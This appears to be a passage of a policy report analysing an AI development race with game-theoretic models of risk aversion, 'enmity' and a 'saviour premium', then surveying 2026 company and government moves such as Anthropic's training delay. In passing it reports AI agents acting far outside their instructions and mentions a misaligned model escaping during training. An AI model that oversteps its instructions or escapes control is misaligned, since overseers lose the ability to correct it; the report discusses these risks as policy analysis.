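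Inspections can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this conflict between openness and security. The conflict is worst for technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike and that are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which no economy depends on yet. Developing it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

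A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden system. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Self-improving AI might reduce the computing power needed by finding better algorithms, and Conitzer points out that there may be no single moment when self-improvement begins. An agreement would have to define clearly what it forbids, and inspectors would have to discover a violation before it gave the violator a lead worth having.

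## Does risk aversion make a competitor more cautious?

A risk-averse competitor, whose utility is concave, minds a catastrophe more than one with linear utility would, which gives it a reason to slow down. But it also minds losing more, which gives it a reason to hurry. The relative strength of these two concerns is measured by enmity, which is the utility gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and catastrophe.

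In the earlier worked example, a safe win leaves a side with 190 units of resources, a safe loss leaves it with 10, and catastrophe is as bad as having 0.01. The fall from winning to catastrophe then has two parts, from 190 units to 10 and from 10 to 0.01. Utility has a different scale in each row of the table, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Relative risk aversion | Utility lost between winning and losing | Utility lost between losing and catastrophe | Enmity |
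|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 180 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.9 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 99.9 | 0.001 |

With linear utility, a side that loses the race has lost 95 percent of what a catastrophe could take from it, so it has little left to lose. With logarithmic utility, it has lost only 30 percent, because its last 10 units are worth more than the other 180. Concave utility increases both the fear of losing the race and the fear of catastrophe, but it increases the fear of catastrophe more.

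### Why concave utility lowers enmity

This holds for every concave utility function, as long as catastrophe is worse than losing. Let *W*, *L* and *K* be the resources that are as good as a win, a loss and a catastrophe, with *K* below *L* and *L* below *W*. With linear utility, enmity is

*λ* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *K*).

Now consider a gamble that brings catastrophe with probability *λ* and a win otherwise. On average it provides *λK* + (1 − *λ*)*W*, which equals *L*. A competitor with linear utility therefore considers the gamble exactly as good as a certain safe loss. A competitor with a concave utility function *u* prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so for this competitor

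*u*(*L*) > *λu*(*K*) + (1 − *λ*)*u*(*W*).

Subtracting both sides from *u*(*W*) gives

*u*(*W*) − *u*(*L*) < *λ*[*u*(*W*) − *u*(*K*)].

Dividing by the bracket leaves the competitor's enmity on the left and *λ* on the right, so its enmity is lower than with linear utility. By the same argument, with utilities in place of resources, making utility even more concave lowers enmity further.

The proof also shows that enmity is the highest risk of catastrophe a side would accept to turn a certain safe loss into a win. In the example, that limit is 95 percent for a side with linear utility and 30 percent for a side with logarithmic utility.

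### Two race models with concave utility

Armstrong and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, take the utility of each outcome as given. In both models a race can end only in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe, so the shape of the utility function affects the competitors' choices only through enmity. Roussel and colleagues don't use the term, but their payoffs of 1, 1 − *w* and −*C* amount to an enmity of *w*/(1 + *C*), where *w* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe.

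Their thresholds can therefore also be written in terms of enmity. When the states are level and technological uncertainty is 0.1, pausing is the best reply to a pause if enmity is below about 0.39, but the best reply to a race only if enmity is below about 0.10.

Neither paper varies risk aversion, so the results below are this report's own calculations from their formulas. The third column shows the average risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model when two teams know each other's capabilities and the maximum capability, *m*, is 1. The last column shows the stable outcomes in Roussel and colleagues' model.

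| Relative risk aversion | Enmity | Average risk of disaster | Stable outcome between level states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.95 | 65% | Both race |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 58% | Both race |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.30 | 27% | Both pause, or both race |
| 1.5 | 0.025 | 2.4% | Both pause |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1% | Both pause |

Risk aversion lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the trailing team no longer thinks overtaking is worth the danger. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and utility is linear, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.32 to stay in front. With the same lead and logarithmic utility, the leader can take complete precautions, because the trailing team would rather lose safely than win with a 30 percent risk of disaster.

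The size of the improvement depends on what the teams know.

| What the two teams know | Risk with linear utility | Risk with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 47% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 66% | 49% |
| Both capabilities | 65% | 27% |

Risk aversion helps least when each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then take fewer precautions, so a team that became more careful might let a more reckless rival win. Even with a relative risk aversion of 2, the average risk of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Risk aversion also helps less when there are more competitors. With five teams and public capabilities, logarithmic utility lowers the risk from 82 to 51 percent.

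In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with linear utility does better by racing whatever its rival does. Logarithmic utility, which makes a state risk-averse, turns the race into a trust game, in which a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 66 percent likely to pause too. Pausing alone still isn't justified, because an enmity of 0.30 is three times the highest level at which it would be.

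That figure assumes two states that pause still compete for the whole prize, with even odds of getting 190 units or 10. If they agreed to take 100 units each, pausing together would be worth more, and a 32 percent chance that the rival would pause would be enough to justify pausing. With linear utility, the agreement would make no difference, because 100 units are worth the same as the gamble.

In the example, the states face a trust game only if their relative risk aversion falls in a narrow range, between about 0.92 and 1.25. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. The upper limit depends heavily on the value assigned to catastrophe, as the break-even risk did for a single decision-maker. With logarithmic utility, a state would pause against a racing rival only if catastrophe were as bad as having 0.00000000005 units.

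Greater technological uncertainty makes it easier to justify pausing alone. If uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state's best reply to a racing rival is to pause as long as enmity is below about 0.32, which is just high enough to include logarithmic utility. A gap in capability can have the opposite effect on the weaker state. When uncertainty is 0.1 and the leader's advantage is 0.2, a leader with logarithmic utility pauses whatever its rival does, but a laggard with the same utility races.

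### When losing is close to catastrophe

In these calculations the loser still ends up with ten times its present resources. Many supporters of a race expect losing to be much worse, such as military defeat or permanent domination by the rival. The next table keeps a win at 190 units and catastrophe at 0.01, and changes only the value of losing.

| Losing is as bad as having | Enmity, linear | Enmity, logarithmic | Enmity, relative risk aversion of 2 |
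|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 1 unit | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 units | Just under 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 units | Just over 1 | 1.23 | 10 |

If losing is as bad as having 0.05 units, logarithmic utility lowers enmity only to 0.84. At that level of enmity, the average risk in Armstrong and colleagues' public case is 60 percent, compared with 67 percent for linear utility, and evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model race whatever the other does.

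Logarithmic utility produces a trust game only if the loser can expect at least 4.2 units, more than four times what it has today. A state that expected to be no better off than now after losing would have an enmity of 0.53, so it would race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the loser sharing in the benefits of AI, as well as on fear of catastrophe.

In the last row, losing is worse than catastrophe, so enmity is above 1. The proof then works in reverse, because catastrophe is the middle outcome and concave utility magnifies the difference between it and defeat. With linear utility, this side considers defeat and catastrophe almost equally bad. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it considers defeat ten times as bad as catastrophe, relative to winning, so the shared loss does little to deter it. It would even choose certain catastrophe over its rival's safe victory. A ruler who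 expected to die after a defeat might have such preferences, though the ruler's citizens probably wouldn't.

Roussel and colleagues' model, like Armstrong and colleagues', leaves out enmities above 1, because its loser never gets less than 0 and a catastrophe is never worth more than 0.

### Contests without a shared disaster

Economists studied risk-averse competitors long before anyone modelled an AI race. In their models, each player spends money or effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, and no disaster can ruin everyone. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found that the more risk-averse player always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where the loser doesn't have to pay for its effort. Without limited liability, the more risk-averse player may or may not have the better chance. If the players divide the prize according to their efforts,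 risk aversion makes no difference because there is no risk.

The ambiguity comes from two opposing effects, which *Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) compares to buying lottery tickets. Buying more tickets makes a player less likely to lose, which appeals to a cautious player. Sahm calls this the self-protection effect. But the player has to pay for the tickets even if it loses, which would leave it with less money when it needed money most. Sahm calls this the gambling effect.

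In some cases the opposing effects of risk aversion cancel exactly. In Sahm's example, a player who cares only about the average and variance of its winnings competes against one who cares only about the average. Both spend the same amount and have equal odds of winning. Variance is highest at even odds, so a small change in the chance of winning barely affects it.

Most cautious people also have what economists call prudence, or aversion to downside risk. A prudent person finds a given gamble harder to bear when poor than when rich. Any utility function with constant relative risk aversion above zero, such as logarithmic utility, has this property. Spending on the contest makes a player poorer whatever happens, so prudence strengthens the gambling effect. Sahm proves that two identical players spend less when they become both more risk averse and more averse to downside risk.

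The result reverses when only the winner pays. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a new professional golfer whose sponsor covers all expenses in return for a share of any winnings. If the golfer loses, he is no poorer than before. More effort makes a loss less likely without making it worse, so a more risk-averse golfer tries harder.

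In an invented example, two players each have 100 units and compete for a prize of another 100. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The table shows how much each player spends in equilibrium in both cases.

| Who pays for the effort | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 25 | 22.4 |
| Only the winner | 33.3 | 38.6 |

In most experiments that Sahm reviews, risk aversion significantly reduces effort. This fits the top row, but players can differ in other ways. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* finds, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that becoming more risk averse worsens a player's odds unless the player already has a large enough advantage. Ireland (2004) shows that total aggression falls as players become more risk averse, but that the more risk-averse players may still be the more aggressive ones. This can happen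 because a player can avoid uncertainty either by barely competing or by spending enough to be almost sure of winning.

### Paying to make a loss less likely

A competitor that races to avoid coming second is doing what economists call self-protection, which means spending money or effort to make a loss less likely, as with burglar alarms and vaccines. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) show that more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but don't necessarily buy more self-protection.

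This is because self-protection can fail. Self-insurance moves money from good outcomes to bad ones, but self-protection costs the same in both, so someone who pays for it and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had done nothing.

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives an example in which someone with 200 units has a 65 percent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to lower that chance to 35 percent. The average outcome is 135 units either way, with the same variance, but paying lowers the worst outcome from 100 units to 70. A person with logarithmic utility would therefore refuse to pay. By a calculation from Peter's numbers, this person would value the original gamble the same as a sure 127.5 units, and the gamble with protection the same as a sure 124.6.

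Self-protection, or spending to make a loss less likely, appeals more to cautious people when the loss is already unlikely, because they are then less likely to pay and suffer the loss anyway. Peter reports a result by Jullien and colleagues that greater risk aversion increases self-protection only if the chance of loss is below some threshold. That threshold depends on the preferences of the people being compared, so the result is hard to test. Still, it suggests why caution might affect the two sides of a contest differently. A strong leader has a small chance of losing and may spend more to reduce it, while a weak laggard would probably spend the money and lose anyway.

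A competitor in an AI race can move faster by cutting precautions, but this raises the risk of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the cuts raise that risk only if the competitor wins, since a loser's precautions don't matter. The sponsored golfer is in a similar position, and there caution leads to more effort. In the race, however, concave utility makes the teams take less risk.

The results differ because of what the winner can lose. A golfer who wins and pays the sponsor is still better off than one who loses, so winning protects him from the worst outcome. A competitor that wins an AI race through haste may cause a catastrophe, which would leave it worse off than if it had lost. If losing were the worst outcome, winning would protect the competitor too, and risk aversion would make it race harder. Risk aversion therefore makes a competitor more cautious only if it considers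 catastrophe worse than losing.

Real competitors also pay for chips and staff, and the theory of ordinary contests applies to that spending. A founder whose investors bear the cost of failure is in much the same position as the golfer. Risk aversion could lead such a founder both to spend more on chips and to test more carefully.

### Risk aversion in models of AI races

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues allow any degree of concavity in utility, but readers have to decide what enmity a given attitude to risk implies. The models of Emery-Xu and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues also start from the utilities of winning, losing and disaster. Tan and Gan instead assume linear utility, so their competitors are indifferent to risk. Contest theory allows for concave utility over resources but leaves out the shared disaster. Jones's model includes concave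 utility and extinction but has no rival.

Gan notes that attitudes to risk affect effort and the chance of winning, and that the direction of these effects depends on liability. His laboratories get 4*B* for a safe win and *B*, the value of their ordinary business, for a safe loss. If they had logarithmic utility and considered catastrophe as bad as being left with a hundredth of *B*, their enmity would fall from 0.75 to 0.23.

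A month of delay would still lower a laboratory's chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points. But with catastrophe as the zero point for utility, the laboratory's expected utility would fall by about 0.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent. If delay still reduced the value of the future by 0.25 percent a month, a laboratory would accept another month of delay whenever that removed at least 2.1 percent of the hazard, compared with 8.3 percent in Gan's race. Based on his results, a 2.1 percent threshold would put the probability of catastrophe between 12 and 33 percent, instead of 75 percent.

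Linear utility is a reasonable assumption for a company's ordinary commercial risks if its shareholders also own many other companies, because they would lose little if one failed. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe, which would destroy all their investments at once and might kill them.

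## What if each competitor expects to be the safer winner?

Tan's result that the shared loss cancels out holds only if both systems are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Many competitors don't believe they are. A developer that considers its rivals careless may conclude that everyone would be safer if it came first. In that case, the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason the developer has to race. Tan calls this motive benevolent preemption and the value it adds to leading the "saviour premium".

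### How the premium works

Let *a* be the chance that a side's own system is aligned and *b* the chance that its rival's is. As before, *V* is the value of an aligned system, *I* the cost of deploying it and *C* the cost of a catastrophe to each side. The follower gets no share of the prize. Leading is then worth

*aV* − (1 − *a*)*C* − *I*,

and following is worth −(1 − *b*)*C*. The difference is

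*aV* − *I* + (*a* − *b*)*C*.

If the systems are equally safe, the last term is zero and *C* disappears. If the side's own system is safer, the last term is the saviour premium. For example, if a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and the side's own system is 5 percentage points less likely to cause one, the premium adds 5 units to the value of leading.

In the running example, AI is worth 2.5, deployment costs 1 and the side's own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned. If the rival's system has a 75 percent chance, leading is worth −19 and following is worth −25. Leading is therefore better by 6 units, of which 1 comes from the prize and 5 come from the lower risk of catastrophe. The table shows the results for different losses from catastrophe.

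| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Advantage of leading if equally safe | Advantage if the rival is 5 points less safe | With the premium, deploys if AI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | −5 |

Above a loss of 20, the side would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying. Deployment would be worthwhile in itself only at the survival threshold, which is 26.25 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100. The premium therefore widens the suicide region by reducing its lower limit, and a worse catastrophe widens it by raising its upper limit.

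The gain from leading depends only on the difference in safety between the two systems, so the safer side's system can still be very dangerous. If one side's system had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's had a 95 percent chance, the first side would get the same 5 units for leading.

### Risk aversion can make the premium larger

In the race models of the previous section, risk aversion made competitors more careful. It can also make a side that trusts its own system more eager to lead. If *d* is the risk from its own system and *d*′ the risk from its rival's, leading is better than following by

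(1 − *d*)[*u*(win) − *u*(loss)] + (*d*′ − *d*)[*u*(loss) − *u*(catastrophe)].

The second term is the premium. Concave utility makes the gap between losing and catastrophe larger relative to the gap between winning and losing. The next table uses the earlier example, in which a win leaves a side with 190 units, a loss leaves it with 10, and catastrophe is as bad as having 0.01. The side's own system has a 20 percent risk of causing catastrophe, and its rival's system has a 25 percent risk.

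| Relative risk aversion | Value of winning rather than losing | Saviour premium | Premium's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 144 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.36 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5.0 | 98.5% |

A side with a relative risk aversion of 2 cares almost only about whose system is safer. It would readily stand aside for a rival it considered more careful, though it would much prefer a riskless agreed share to either racing or standing aside. But if it sees no prospect of an agreement and considers its rival less careful, its fear of catastrophe makes it race.

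### When both sides believe it

If two rivals each believe their own system is the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong, and both may be. Suppose each puts its own chance of alignment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, when the true figure for both is 75 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, each thinks leading is 6 units better than following, though the real advantage is less than 1 unit.

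Tan connects this problem to the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. If several well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take it too often, because one actor who overestimates the benefits is enough. Suppose that deployment would be a mistake and that each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Rendall and colleagues apply the same idea to superintelligence, where even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe.

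Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but the two differ. The curse arises when an actor is too optimistic about the step itself, even if it has no rival. A would-be saviour can know that deployment is a bad bet and deploy anyway, because it expects a worse outcome if somebody else deploys instead.

In both cases, though, the actor with the largest error tends to move first. For example, suppose two developers are equally safe and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10. One judges the safety of both correctly and deploys once AI is worth 1.25. The other underestimates its rival's chance of alignment by 4 percentage points and deploys at 0.75. This error wins the second developer the race without making anyone safer.

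### Would the rival really go first?

The premium assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. If the rival might hold back too, a side that deploys to prevent a riskier deployment could cause a catastrophe that nobody would otherwise have caused. Suppose each side gets 0 if neither deploys, the system of the side making the choice carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to deploy for going first to be the better choice.

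| Risk from the rival's system | Saviour premium | Rival must be at least this likely to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 95% |
| 25% | 5 | 76% |
| 40% | 20 | 48% |
| 80% | 60 | 24% |

As the catastrophe gets worse, this probability approaches the side's own risk divided by its rival's. A developer half as dangerous as its rival should therefore be at least 50 percent sure that the rival would deploy. One that is only slightly safer needs to be nearly certain.

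Rendall and colleagues doubt that China, the rival most often named in the United States, is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American rush would add a danger instead of replacing a Chinese one, and it might persuade China to start racing.

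### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that believes it is safer than its rival may be right. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Practices also change within a company. Tan notes that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the safety of superintelligent systems in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. If one system is 5 points safer, its developer protects both itself and its rival by coming first.

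A leader can also use its lead to become safer. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment. This agrees with the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. There, the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is.

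Racing can eliminate this margin before any developer uses it to improve safety. In Tan's model, at the learning speed assumed earlier, raising the chance of alignment from 75 to 80 percent takes a little over five months. If a careful developer on track for 80 percent moves its deployment forward by more than that to be sure of beating a rival at 75 percent, its system will be less safe than the rival's.

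Rendall and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, warn that such a plan could lead to war or to dictatorship at home. The plan also assumes that the leader would want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Tan adds that a real difference in safety might still change, since developers choose how much to invest in alignment.

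Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His "Race to the Top" strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies adopt them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, but says it would still work, though less powerfully, for a company that wasn't in front. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running both races at once and drawing others into both.

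Some of his reasoning is still close to that of Tan's would-be saviour. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is mainly a fear of losing, which would remain even if the authoritarian state's system were perfectly aligned, so it raises enmity rather than the saviour premium. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A developer that cared only about being safer than its rival would not have that reason to stop.

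### What companies and governments did in 2026

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that AI agents had acted far outside their instructions in recent incidents at several companies. He said an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depended on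 rivals, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said that his company would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but would not help if a system escaped during training or internal use.

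Evaluators working inside several companies could test the belief behind the saviour premium, because they would see whose precautions were better. But neither these evaluators nor the audits in September's White House accord on superintelligence would slow anyone down by themselves. Amodei welcomed the accord as a call for steps similar to his own. He also welcomed an American plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents, which could help contain an accident without requiring either government to give up any lead.

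President Trump rejected a slowdown, declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote him and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had stressed in August the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given China grounds for suspicion, since he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from overtaking, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) points out.

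In these statements, Trump and Zuckerberg both describe the race in terms of winning and losing, and neither mentions a loss that the winner would share. This doesn't show that they ignore catastrophe. They may think that it is unlikely, or that a slowdown wouldn't prevent it.

### How much Anthropic gave up

On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company said no incident had prompted the training delay and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

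Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to improve its successors. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait much longer. The last column shows the total wait over six generations of models, the number Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Who would observe it | Total over six generations |
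|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic alone | 12 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | Every frontier company, by law | 12 to 18 months |

The longer wait would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits because older models could continue the research during each wait. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

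This is roughly how a company would behave if it counted the shared loss but feared its rivals. It would accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if everybody had to join. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article critical of him. In Gan's model, a six-week delay would reduce the expected payoff of one of three equally advanced laboratories by about 3.8 percent. A purely commercial laboratory would accept that only if the delay raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about as much. The actual loss was probably smaller, since Anthropic postponed training one model, not all of its research.

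Not all of its rivals followed. The head of Google's AI laboratory had supported Amodei in September, but according to the same article, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Anthropic's restraint could also have had ordinary business benefits. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract staff, caution helps a company recruit engineers, whom every laboratory is short of. A company might therefore delay a model even if it didn't care about the shared loss.

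Security is just as ambiguous. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during the delay. Better security makes it harder both for a misaligned model to escape and for a competitor to steal the model. Preventing theft would protect Anthropic's lead even if catastrophe were impossible.

Liability gives a company another private reason to be careful. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei wants new rules to leave companies open to civil lawsuits. So a developer might slow down just to avoid paying for a survivable accident.

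Anthropic also had investors to consider. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown in September. It went public in November, and its shares were up about 8 percent early on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

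Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A speed limit shared by all companies would suit the leader, because its lead would be harder to close. Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of this objection, but rivals at the frontier would still find it harder to catch up.

Diario TI reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. If the company extended its delay beyond January while a rival overtook it, commercial motives would be a much less convincing explanation for the delay.
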